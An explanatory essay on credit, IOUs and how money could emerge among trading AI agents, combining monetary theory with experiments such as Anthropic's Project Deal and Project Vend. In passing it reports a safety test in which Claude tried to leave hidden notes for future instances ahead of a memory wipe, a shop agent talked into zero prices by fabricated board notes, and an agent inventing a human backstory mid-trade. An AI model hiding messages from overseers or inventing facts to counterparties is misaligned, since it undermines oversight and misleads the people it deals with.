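# Credit, Currency and Instability in Economies of AI Agents

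## What an economy of AI agents is

An economy of AI agents is a market, or a set of connected markets, in which programs buy, sell and negotiate with one another. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions over many steps with little supervision. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) study agents that search, negotiate and transact in markets for their principals, the people or organisations they act for. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast "sandbox economy" of agents to emerge without anyone planning it. Agents can settle their trades with ordinary money or with promises, which, unlike completed payments, may later be broken.

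In a hypothetical case, a law firm's agent needs 200 pages of German court records in English by this evening, and a translation company's agent quotes $30. The law firm's agent has used up its budget for the day, but it can check databases, and the translation company has 3,000 customer records that need checking by Friday. At a going rate of one cent a record, that job is also worth $30. The law firm's agent sends a signed message promising to check 3,000 records by noon on Friday for whoever holds the message. The translation company's agent accepts it and delivers the translation.

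The translation company has now given credit, which means handing something over today in return for a promise of something later. The signed message is an IOU, a recorded promise by a named agent to pay or to do work. It is not much like money yet. But suppose the translation company finds that its records are fine and that it needs some scanning instead. Its agent offers the IOU to a scanning company's agent, which has no records to check either but expects to find somebody who has. The scanning company's agent accepts the IOU for $28 worth of scanning, $2 less than its full value, in case it can't pass the IOU on or redeem it. The IOU is now working as a quasi-currency, which is something other than official money that agents accept as payment because they expect others to accept or honour it.

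The checking may not happen at noon on Friday. That would be a default, a failure to pay a debt or do promised work when it is due. The reason for the default matters. If the law firm is bankrupt, whoever holds the IOU has probably lost most of the $30. If a client owes the firm $400 and will pay on Monday, the firm can eventually meet all its debts but can't meet this one today because it lacks liquidity, the ability to make a payment now.

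To settle who owes the work, Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's principle that an agreement made with another person's authority binds that person. On this view the law firm owes the 3,000 records, provided that its agent stayed within its authority. That can be hard to ensure. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the goals that a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, because nobody can write down every case in advance. Training also leaves a model's workings opaque, so nobody can be sure what the resulting agent is optimising. An agent may therefore promise things that its principal would never have agreed to.

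### What can serve as money

Economists usually say that money has three functions. A medium of exchange is something traders accept in order to trade it for something else, rather than to use it. A unit of account is the measure in which they state prices and debts. A store of value keeps its purchasing power over time. Dollars perform all three functions reasonably well, but the substitutes available to agents are less consistent across the three.

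| | Medium of exchange | Unit of account | Store of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOU for work | Yes, if a third agent will take it | Poor, since each IOU names its own issuer and its own job | Until it falls due, if the issuer delivers |
| Computing credit | Only where the provider allows transfers | Good for work that models do | Until it expires, while the provider honours it |
| Reputation score | No, unless a platform makes the points transferable | Rarely, since it ranks agents and does not price goods | Partly, since good conduct now can earn better terms later |

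A computing credit is a prepaid claim on a provider's models, so a customer who holds one is in effect lending to the provider. Providers commonly measure usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that tokens already serve as both a unit of account and a medium of exchange, because the whole industry bills by them. The claim that they are a unit of account is convincing. The claim that they are a medium of exchange is less so, because a model uses up tokens as it works, and nobody receives one in payment and then spends it again. Unspent credits could circulate, but credits from two providers would be awkward to price against each other because, as the paper notes, tokens vary in how useful they are. How well a credit stores value depends on whether it is written in tokens or dollars.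 If computing gets cheaper, a claim on a million tokens loses value in dollars, while a claim on $100 of computing buys more tokens.

An agent cannot normally transfer its reputation, but Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes using it as collateral. An agent with no assets would borrow against its record of past work, and a default would damage that record and reduce the agent's future business. Each type of task would need its own score, since an agent that reviews code reliably may write poorly. Because reputation used this way only backs payments, a platform that wants something spendable can issue scrip, tokens that agents earn by working inside the system and spend there on the work of others.

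### How AI agents differ from human traders

It would be convenient if economists could take their existing models and write "AI agent" wherever they used to write "person". Hadfield and Koh see the temptation, since experiments have found language models that choose much as the rational actor of the textbooks does, and others that show biases like those of humans. They resist it. Other work disputes whether the models have stable preferences at all, findings about one generation may not hold for the next, and small differences in individual behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another. Some differences, however, do not depend on a model's psychology:

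- An operator can copy an agent, with its skills and its instructions, as often as it can pay for the computing.
- An operator can reset an agent and wipe its memory. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude, the model made by the company Anthropic, anticipated such a wipe and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.
- A new model version can take over behind the same name and the same account.
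- Agents run without sleep, at high speed and on many jobs in parallel. Xu imagines a single agent doing millions of tasks a day, each worth a fraction of a cent.
- Two agents might be able to read each other's source code before they deal.
- An agent may own nothing and have no legal standing. As Xu describes the present position, a human intermediary holds the bank account or the cryptographic keys, and no court can fine or imprison the agent itself.

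### What agents do in markets now

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluator, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it had to keep stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The experiment then moved to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists dealt with the agent over a chat channel and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, the second time with fabricated notes of a board meeting. The shop finished more than $1,000 in the red. Its customers were people with time to spare, so the episode is better evidence about manipulation than about how agents trade with each other.

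The clearest evidence for this is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For one week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings on Slack, a workplace chat system. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, then used the answers as instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then wrote listings, made offers and haggled without human intervention, using ordinary language and no fixed protocol. One agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. In total, the agents closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000.

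Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38. The people with weaker agents did not notice, and the fairness ratings for the two models' deals were practically identical. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. The participants were volunteers at an AI company and both models are now about a year old, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to other markets.

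Agents had little opportunity to lend or default in this experiment. Anthropic describes no loans or IOUs between them. It settled the balances afterwards by giving each person a gift card for $100, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought, and it had promised participants beforehand that the exchanges would really take place. Every deal was still a promise in a loose sense, since the agents agreed first and the people handed over the goods later. One deal even promised a future service. An agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, another agent accepted on behalf of a colleague, and the people went through with it. But colleagues who will meet again in the office have reasons to keep their word that strangers lack, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether agents can tell a good promise from a bad one.

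Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, had agents trade books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent onto an open trading floor to find them something they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well the agent knew its principal. The agent's ranking matched the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents traded well on what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Anthropic's summary of the project mentions no credit, and a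 market in which people bring one book and hope to leave with another is close to barter.

### How agents pay

In February 2026, when tens of thousands of agents had gathered on a social network called Moltbook, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, asked what would happen once such agents had a currency in which to trade with each other. An agent can already pay with its principal's card or bank account, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds signed records of what the principal authorised. It can also draw on an account with a computing provider or pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under x402, a protocol that the exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, a web server answers a request with a price, and the agent signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request. The main argument for the wallet is that it allows very small payments. Xu, who is arguing for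 blockchains rather than measuring their use, points out that card processors charge a minimum of about $0.30, which is 300 times the price of a $0.001 request to a model. It is uncertain how much real trade runs through these systems. A public blockchain records that one wallet paid another, but not whether the same developer owned both, whether the payment was a test, or whether the buyer was speculating on a new coin, so a raw count of transactions can badly overstate trade between agents. The figures for computing are firmer, but they measure how much customers consumed, not how much agents paid each other. He and colleagues report that weekly use of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

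### Acting for people and imitating them

Researchers also use language models to stand in for people in simulated economies. A model plays a shopper, a worker or a bank depositor, with an invented name and wage, and the researcher checks whether the resulting economy looks like a human one. These simulations superficially resemble Project Deal, in which programs haggled in English, but the two kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

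Suppose a hundred depositors played by a language model hear a rumour and rush to withdraw their savings. Researchers can compare the rush with records of real panics to test whether the model reproduces human behaviour. The rush is much weaker evidence about whether agents that manage company cash would do the same, because the model may be acting out what depositors do in its training text, and it might behave quite differently if instructed to look after a particular firm's money. Conversely, the 186 deals in Project Deal are evidence about Claude agents, but they do not show what prices the 69 employees would have reached by haggling in person.

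In practice the distinction is not always clear. While arranging the day with the dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply, saying it had been busy since moving into a new place. It had made this up, and Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human on the internet. According to PYMNTS, the shopkeeping agent once announced that it would appear in person the next day in a blazer and a red tie. An agent that starts playing a human in the middle of a trade could plausibly adopt human trading habits too, including bad ones. Simulated economies therefore provide some evidence about real agents. They can show that a model is capable of hoarding or panicking, but not how often it would do so with a principal's money.

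## From barter to a shared means of payment

The law firm's agent in the earlier example needed a translation, and the translation company happened to need records checked. Economists call this a double coincidence of wants, where each trader has what the other wants at that moment, and they usually trace the idea to William Stanley Jevons's *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875). Barter depends on such coincidences, which become rare as an economy grows more varied. If there are ten equally common services, and each agent supplies one and wants one of the other nine, a random partner has a one in ten chance of supplying what an agent wants and, if it does, a one in nine chance of wanting what the agent supplies. Only one meeting in 90 therefore allows a swap, and with 100 services only one in 9,900 does.

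Finding a swap can be a problem for AI agents as well as for slower humans. An agent can send 9,900 messages without much trouble, but no amount of searching finds a swap that doesn't exist. Suppose each agent in a group owns one unique good and wants another agent's good, with wants assigned at random so that no two agents want the same one. In all but the smallest groups, the expected number of pairs who want each other's goods is about one half, however many agents join. In a group of 100, about 99 agents therefore need a longer chain, such as one in which A's good goes to B, B's goes to C and C's goes to A. Either everyone in the chain trades at once, or someone gives something up before getting anything useful in return.

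A computer can easily arrange simultaneous trades if every agent has one item and wants one specific item. Proposals that specify quantities, such as 40 pages of translation for 4,000 records, are harder to combine. *On the computational complexity of the maximum trade problem* proves that picking the largest possible number of compatible trades from a list of such proposals is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Approximate answers may be good enough, so the proof doesn't rule out large-scale barter by computer.

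### Goods that pass from hand to hand

The alternative is for agents to accept something they have no use for and pass it on. Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, built the standard model of how this can work. It has three goods and three equally common types of agent:

| Type of agent | Produces | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good 2 | Good 1 |
| 2 | Good 3 | Good 2 |
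| 3 | Good 1 | Good 3 |

Good 1 is the cheapest to store and good 3 the most expensive. An agent can hold one unit of one good. In each period, agents meet in random pairs and swap goods if both agree. An agent that gets the good it wants consumes it, gains a benefit u and produces a new unit. Nobody can barter their own product directly for the good they want. For instance, type 1 produces what type 2 wants, but type 2 produces good 3, which type 1 does not consume.

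In Kiyotaki and Wright's "fundamental equilibrium", type 2 agents get around this by swapping good 3 for good 1 when they meet a type 3 agent, then carrying good 1 until they meet a type 1 agent who will give them good 2. Good 1 becomes money because it is cheap to store. At any time, half of the type 2 agents are holding it.

In the speculative equilibrium, type 1 agents also accept good 3, although it has the highest storage cost, because they expect to trade it away quickly. A type 1 agent holding good 2 can get good 1 only from type 2 agents, and only half of them have it. If it held good 3, it could trade with type 3 agents instead, all of whom have good 1. Each type makes up a third of the population, so switching to good 3 raises the agent's chance of getting good 1 at its next meeting from one sixth to one third. For very patient agents, the switch is worthwhile if u/6 is more than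 the extra storage cost. If the storage cost is 1 for good 2 and 20 for good 3, the extra cost is 19. With u = 100 the gain is 16.7 and the agent should refuse good 3, but with u = 500 the gain is 83 and it should accept.

### Programs that learn to use money

Kiyotaki and Wright assumed that agents know how the goods are distributed and always choose the best response. Ramon Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Thomas Sargent (1990) asked whether much simpler agents would end up trading in the same way. Their agents were programs with a list of if-then rules, such as "if I hold good 2 and my partner holds good 1, offer to trade". Each rule had a strength, which was a running average of the benefit it had brought, and the agent followed the strongest rule that fitted the situation. When an agent consumed the good it wanted, the benefit went to the rule for consuming, which passed part of it back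 to the trading rule that had obtained the good. That rule in turn passed part of its own strength to the rule before it. The benefit could therefore strengthen a rule that had earlier led the agent to accept a good it had no use for itself.

QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a lecture with open code, rebuilds these experiments. It uses 50 agents of each type, the storage costs above and u = 100. The agents started with all 72 possible trading rules at equal strength, and after 1,000 periods their holdings were within three percentage points of the fundamental equilibrium.

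They ended there with u = 500 as well, which contradicts the theory. Type 1 agents should have held good 3 about 29% of the time, but they never held it. They had learned an overly general rule, to consume whatever they had, so a type 1 agent that obtained good 3 would have consumed it for no benefit instead of trading it. Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent attribute this to the agents' early impatience. By the time an agent has enough experience to wait for a reward, the others have stopped speculating, so it would gain nothing by speculating itself.

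Their most relevant experiment for agent currencies added a token that nobody could consume and that cost nothing to store. In the rebuilt version, 48 of the 150 agents received one at the start. After 1,250 periods, between 22% and 37% of each type held a token. These shares are weak evidence that the tokens had become a means of payment, because the tokens could not be destroyed and some agents had to be holding them. The stronger evidence is that the tokens kept circulating, with agents of every type accepting and spending them, even though nobody had told the agents what the tokens were for. However, the result comes from one run, and QuantEcon warns that populations starting with random rules, as this one did, sometimes settle into a pattern with little trade.

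### When to accept a worthless token

Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, moved to a simpler type of model, a version of which gives an exact condition for accepting such a token. A share M of the agents hold one token each, and the rest hold none. Nobody can hold two. An agent meets others at rate α, and a fraction x of them can supply the service it wants, so useful meetings arrive at rate αx. A service is worth u to the agent that receives it and costs the supplier c. Agents discount the future at rate r, and there is no barter. Write V₁ for the value of being an agent with a token and V₀ for the value of being an agent without one. If everybody accepts tokens, then

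rV₁ = αx(1 − M)(u + V₀ − V₁)

rV₀ = αxM(V₁ − V₀ − c)

The first equation describes spending. An agent with a token has to find a supplier without one; it then receives u and loses the token. The second describes earning, where an agent without a token meets a holder who wants its service, pays the cost c and gains the token. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the value of a token:

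V₁ − V₀ = αx[(1 − M)u + Mc] / (r + αx)

An agent should work for a token if the token is worth at least c. Putting c on the other side and simplifying leaves

αx(1 − M)(u − c) ≥ rc

Roughly, the expected gain from spending the token later has to make up for doing the work now. Suppose αx = 0.1 per day, so a useful meeting happens every ten days on average, with u = 2, c = 1 and r = 0.01 per day. If half the agents hold tokens, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.01. The token is worth 1.36, which is more than c, so the agent accepts it. If 95% of agents hold tokens, the left side falls to 0.005. The token is then worth 0.95, which is less than c, and the agent refuses it because almost nobody is left who needs to earn one. With these numbers, agents stop accepting tokens once more than 90% of them hold one, so an issuer can make its tokens unusable by issuing too many.

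This argument assumes that all other agents accept the token. If none do, an agent that works for a token incurs the cost c for something it can never spend, so it should refuse too. Universal refusal is therefore also an equilibrium, with the same costs and benefits. If other agents accept with probability p, the left side of the condition is multiplied by p. At M = 0.5, the two sides are equal when p = 0.2, which is the tipping point between the two equilibria. An agent should accept the token if it expects more than a fifth of suppliers to do so, and refuse it if it expects fewer.

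Equilibria in which an intrinsically worthless token has value are not especially fragile in theory. Kiyotaki's *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Money* (1989) shows that such an equilibrium can survive transaction costs, storage costs and taxes on the use of money. *Existence of Steady States With Positive Consumption in the Kiyotaki-Wright Model* (1991) proves that there is always a steady state in which everyone accepts an object that is cheapest to store. But storage cost gives software agents no reason to settle on the same object, because storing a signed message costs next to nothing, so IOUs, computing credits and cryptocurrency coins are practically tied for cheapest.

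### Money as memory

In *Money Is Memory*, Narayana Kocherlakota (1998) argued that a good enough record could replace tokens. A token is evidence that its holder once supplied something and has not yet received anything for it. If everybody could look up what everybody else had done, this evidence would be redundant. Kocherlakota proved a version of this for a large class of economies in which nobody can commit to future actions. In these economies, traders can use memory to reach any outcome they could reach with money. Memory here means that each agent knows the full history of every agent with whom it has had direct or indirect contact. The proof replaces tokens with imaginary balances, which everyone can work out from the record, and has agents act on those balances as they would have acted on tokens. Memory sometimes allows outcomes that money does not, because a history contains more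 information than a balance.

The token model can illustrate how much more. Drop the tokens and adopt a rule that every agent supplies its service on request, unless the public record contains an unjustified refusal by the agent asking. (Turning away an agent with a bad record is justified.) An agent in good standing receives services at rate αx and performs them at the same rate, so its position is worth αx(u − c)/r. One refusal saves c and forfeits all of that. Obeying the rule pays if

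αx(u − c) ≥ rc

which is the condition for accepting a token without the factor (1 − M). In the numerical example, an agent that refused a job costing 1 would lose future benefits worth 10. The record also allows more trade. A token changes hands only when the customer has one and the supplier doesn't, and with M = 0.5 this is true of one useful meeting in four. With the record, all four lead to a trade.

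Kocherlakota's argument is that a record of past dealings can replace money, but the record has to be public, complete and true. With such a record, the law firm's agent would get its translation because the record showed that it had always done its share. AI agents can easily log everything they do, but ordinary logs meet none of these conditions. The translation company's log covers its own dealings with the law firm but not the firm's dealings with strangers. Somebody has to judge whether a job was done well, and two colluding agents can log jobs that never happened. Companies also have good reasons not to publish a list of everything they have bought.

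Identity is probably the hardest part, because the threat of exclusion works only if the excluded agent can't come back, and an operator can open a new account in seconds. Suppliers can keep cheats from returning as newcomers by refusing agents without a history, but then honest newcomers can't get started. A supplier that takes tokens avoids most of this problem, since it only has to check that the token is genuine and that others are likely to accept it.

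Records could replace money more easily on a platform whose owner controls the accounts and can inspect every job. The owner would still need to summarise thousands of past jobs to help an agent decide whether to accept the next one. The obvious summary is a running total of work done minus work received, and once agents can see and spend that total, it is hard to tell apart from money.

### Language models without money

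In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas tested whether agents built on language models could manage without money. Each agent started with its own good and wanted another. Agents took one action per round over several rounds, and an agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted. Krishnan and Imas describe the agents as state of the art but don't name the models or give the number of runs, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to other models.

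The experiments began with pure barter, which worked in very small groups, but the success rate had dropped below 50% by 8 to 12 agents. A central planner with information about everyone did only slightly better. Letting agents issue IOUs to one another led to some trades but did not work reliably or scale. The final setup was an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers and see market outcomes. Every agent succeeded, and the amount of communication grew only in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

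The IOU result is the most interesting because IOUs could have solved the problem. If A wants B's good, B wants C's and C wants A's, then A can buy from B with an IOU for its own good, B can use the IOU to buy from C, and C can redeem it with A. This only works if B accepts a promise of something it doesn't want. According to Krishnan and Imas, the models could identify in conversation that turning IOUs into money was the smart thing to do, but they didn't do it. When a reader asked where the process broke down, Krishnan replied that the agents "never made the leap". Individual transactions started but went no further unless somebody explicitly told the agents that this was money and they should use it.

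The token model would predict this for agents that doubt whether others will accept a token. Knowing that money is useful doesn't help an agent much if it can't tell which IOU the others will take. IOUs may also have been less attractive in this setting than they would be in a lasting market. An agent that wants only one good has no reason to hold an IOU once it has that good, and if the agents know which round is the last, none should accept an IOU in that round that it can't redeem. One reader suggested giving the agents a memory of failed trades, reputations that affect their ability to transact, and time pressure. Another objected that we can learn little about much more capable models from the behaviour of current ones.

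The planner's poor performance is odd. The exchange got every agent what it wanted, so if the wants were the same in each version, everyone could be satisfied. A planner that knew the wants only had to send each good to the agent that had asked for it, which a short conventional program could do. The problem was therefore more likely in how the planner communicated or carried out its plan. Krishnan and Imas connect the result to Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered across an economy, but a planner that already has the knowledge is not a good test of that argument.

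Krishnan and Imas introduced money and a central exchange together, so the exchange may explain much of the 100% result. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept money throughout and changed only the trading rules. Four buyers and four sellers, played by language models, could each trade one unit per period. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade in a call market, which collects sealed bids and asks and matches them centrally, but only 56.4% when buyers and sellers were paired at random and each side could make one proposal. Prices in the paired deals were close to the competitive level, but many mutually beneficial deals never took place.

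The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% in the call market but 35.2% in a continuous double auction, where agents arrive one at a time and can accept or post offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4% in that auction but only 33.2% in random pairs. The low scores show that money alone was not enough to make these markets efficient.

### Designed and unplanned currencies

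Krishnan and Imas conclude that an efficient agent economy will need institutions that people design for it, including identities, payment systems, formats for quoting prices, reputations and clearinghouses. The opposing view goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Carl Menger, who argued that money can arise without a plan because some goods are easier to resell than others. *Multiscaling edge effects in an agent-based money emergence model* (2013) describes how rule-based simulations in this tradition have produced both the emergence of money from barter and its collapse. In *Competition of Commodities for the Status of Money in an Agent-based Model*, Gębarowski, Drożdż and colleagues (2014) study a model in which agents consider both their own needs and how desirable each good has recently been in the market. One good becomes money for a long stretch, and then another overtakes it.

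These simulations show that money can emerge without being planned, but their programmers had already made the agents pay attention to what others would accept. The learning agents of 1990 had no such built-in rule, but they practised for a thousand periods or more in a very small world. Nioche, Garcia and colleagues point out that several experiments in which trial and error was enough to produce a common medium of exchange had only three goods and gave the participants full information. Using more modern learning methods, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks that learned to produce and barter goods at prices that responded to supply and demand, but this depended on details such as the rewards and the available bartering actions.

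The newest evidence on language models comes from *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), which describes simulated worlds where six GPT or DeepSeek agents at a time lived for 25 days. Each day and each model call used up energy, and an agent that ran out was removed. Agents could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three were available each day. Nobody told them to trade. In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy to one another, many of which kept the recipient from running out, but two of the worlds had no transfers. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans. They counted a loan only if a transfer in the other direction followed within a day, so the figure doesn't measure how often borrowers failed to repay.

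Energy was useful in itself in these worlds, which makes it more like good 1 than like a worthless token. Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which agents could still hold and transfer energy, but running out had no effect. The agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy was useful. They were still interested in trading, but they bartered instead of using the token. They competed for the scarce puzzles, made 36 promises of access to them and exchanged access for votes five times. Four worlds is a small sample, and six agents who can all message one another may have little need for money, but the result fits the equilibrium in which everyone refuses the token.

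The evidence so far favours Krishnan and Imas's account of how language models behave over short periods without instructions. It doesn't establish that a currency needs a whole set of institutions in place before it can spread. In the token model, agents need only a reason to expect that enough others will accept the token, and a public announcement by a popular platform might provide one. With the numbers used above, an operator running slightly more than a fifth of the agents in a market could provide that reason alone by instructing its own copies to accept the token.

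## Promises of future work and what makes them hold

In the earlier example, the translation company delivered its 200 pages in return for a promise that the law firm would check 3,000 records by Friday. By Friday, the law firm already has its translation, and checking the records will take work. A lawsuit over $30 isn't worthwhile, so suppose that nobody can force the firm to do the work. It may still keep its promise because it wants to go on trading. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to what happened before.

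Suppose that an agent that breaks a promise loses its good standing for ever. Let c be the cost of keeping the promise today and v the value that good standing brings in each later period. The discount factor δ is the weight that the agent puts on the next period, and it combines impatience with the chance that the relationship continues. For example, an agent that values next week at 95% of this week, and has a 95% chance of still being in business then, has a δ of about 0.9. Its good standing is worth δv next period, δ²v in the period after that, and so on. These amounts add up to δv/(1 − δ), so the agent should keep its promise if

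c ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the agent's credit limit. If good standing is worth $2 a week, the limit is $18 at δ = 0.9 but only $2 at δ = 0.5. Equivalently, δ must be at least c/(c + v), so a promise that costs $30 to keep needs a δ of at least 30/32, or about 0.94.

The cost c is the debtor's cost of doing the work, which can differ from the work's value to the creditor. If the law firm has idle capacity on Friday and can check the records with $12 of computing, it should keep the promise even at δ = 0.9. If a better-paid job needs the same capacity, the cost could rise to $30 or more. Promises of work therefore cost the debtor little when it has spare capacity, and are most likely to fail when it is busy.

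The limit applies to the agent's total debt. If one default would end its good standing with everybody, an agent that decides to default might as well default on all its IOUs at once and avoid all the work it owes. A creditor who knows about only one IOU can't tell whether the agent is over its limit.

### Known end dates, resets and copies

The calculation changes if both sides know when the relationship will end. Suppose two agents will trade for exactly ten weeks. In week ten the debtor has no future trade to lose, so it should default, and a creditor who expects this gives no credit that week. But then good standing in week nine is worth nothing, so the debtor should default then too. The same reasoning applies to week eight and every week before it, so no credit is possible.

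Slight uncertainty about a borrower's motives can stop this unravelling. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe (1997), in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, describe a model with a fixed end date in which lenders think there is a tiny chance that the borrower has an intrinsic dislike of breaking contracts. A borrower that defaults even once reveals that it has no such dislike, and nobody deals with it afterwards, so an ordinary borrower has a reason to imitate an honest one. A developer that trained its agents to keep promises could make that chance more than tiny, provided that creditors could verify which model they were dealing with.

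For AI agents, it matters whose future the discount factor δ describes. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) presents the ease of copying and ending agents as an advantage, but the same ease gives a creditor reasons to worry.

If an operator wipes an agent's memory every night, and the agent cares only about the day's task, its δ is zero and so is its credit limit. If the agent instead tries to protect an account that survives the wipe, δ need not fall, but the next instance will need a list of what it owes. Copying an agent can let its account borrow more than its credit limit. Suppose the limit is $18 and the operator runs ten copies, each of which borrows $18 from a different lender at once. The account now owes $180, but its good standing is still worth only $18. If a model's retirement date is announced publicly, it acts as a known end date unless a successor takes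 over the debts. Even then, the account's record describes the behaviour of a model that no longer makes the decisions.

Creditors can avoid much of this by lending to the principal's account and treating the program that runs the account as replaceable. They then need to find out how long the principal expects to stay in business, which is a more familiar problem.

### Borrowers who can save

The formula takes v as given. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, asked how much good standing is worth if a defaulter's only punishment is that nobody will lend to it again. They studied loans to poorer countries, whose assets creditors can rarely seize, and concluded that the threat of losing future loans cannot support any debt alone.

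In a simplified example based on Cole and Kehoe's version of the argument, an agent needs money in odd weeks and earns it in even weeks. In week one it borrows $100 to buy computing. In week two its customer pays $150, and the agent repays $110 and keeps $40. It borrows again in week three, and so on. If it instead defaults in week two, it can deposit $90.91 of the $150 with somebody else at the same 10% interest and keep $59.09. By week three the deposit has grown to $100, which pays for the computing. The agent can repeat this forever, keeping $59.09 in each cycle instead of $40, so it no longer needs anyone to lend to it.

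Bulow and Rogoff prove this for much more complicated patterns of borrowing. Roughly, a borrower's debt can't keep growing faster than its income, so at some point the borrower has to pay back more than it receives. If it defaults then, it can save the money it would have paid. A borrower that relied on loans to get through bad periods can use the money to buy insurance, paying in advance so the insurer doesn't have to trust it. They also prove that creditors who can punish a defaulter directly, for instance by blocking its trade, can safely lend up to the expected present value of that punishment, and that a reputation for repaying doesn't raise this limit.

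This argument assumes that the defaulter can save at the market rate in a place its creditors can't reach. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet may well be able to do this. An agent can't if its whole balance is held on a platform that can freeze it, or if its principal has a bank account and an address.

Cole and Kehoe accept the proof but not the conclusion that lending needs direct sanctions. In their model, a government borrows from bankers and also hires workers, whom it could refuse to pay. If it breaks either contract, the workers stop working for it, and it loses the surplus from their labour, which its savings can't replace. The most it can owe the bankers is the present value of that surplus, less the wages it would save by defaulting on everything at once. With the earlier numbers, an agent that gained $2 a week from such a relationship at δ = 0.9, and owed $5 under it,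 could credibly owe a lender another $13.

The other relationship has to stay valuable to the agent. A second set of lenders would not help, because the agent could default on both and save twice as much. The people in the relationship also have to care about the default. Cole and Kehoe's model has another equilibrium, in which workers ignore what happens to bankers and nobody lends. A lender is therefore safer if the agent's customers, or the platform where it finds them, will drop the agent for not repaying.

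In *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009) let interest rates adjust within the model and find that borrowers repay if rates are low enough. Martins-da-Rocha (2014) points out in *Reputation Debt* that Bulow and Rogoff had assumed that rates were fixed and higher than the growth rate. When rates are low, a defaulter's savings earn little, while a borrower in good standing can keep replacing old loans with new ones. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that the resulting economy is equivalent to one with unbacked public debt, which resembles the worthless token of the previous section.

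Bulow and Rogoff discuss some exceptions. If changing lenders is costly, a borrower can credibly promise to repay its current lender up to that cost. Savings may also be a poor substitute for loans if nobody sells insurance against the borrower's particular risks. They doubt this matters much for countries, since commodity prices and demand for exports move with events elsewhere, and a country can buy assets that offset those changes. It could matter more for a small agent, because few insurers would cover a failed job or a sudden rush of customers.

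### New names and the cost of distrust

The discussion so far has assumed that a defaulter keeps its record, but many agents could open a new account instead. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how this affects cooperation. In each period, randomly paired players either cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. A share α of the players leave after each period and newcomers replace them. Everybody can see the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name for free.

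When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who has just defected without good reason. This fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. Everyone could instead stop cooperating forever after a single defection, but then one malicious player or mistyped command would end cooperation across the whole market.

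The solution that still works when players make mistakes is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes defects. This makes a new name unattractive to anyone who already has a good one. If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. In a large population with few mistakes, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. About 5% of the possible gains are therefore lost when α is 0.1, and about 14% when it is 0.25. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Honest newcomers lose out at first, although those who stay recover some of the loss by exploiting later arrivals.

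The cost of replacing a name also limits how much an agent can borrow on reputation alone. An agent that can default and return under a new name loses only what it costs to establish that name, however valuable its future trade is. To borrow $30 on reputation alone, an agent must therefore have a name that would cost at least $30 to replace. This is a problem in markets for agents, where operators may have good reasons to create many short-lived accounts.

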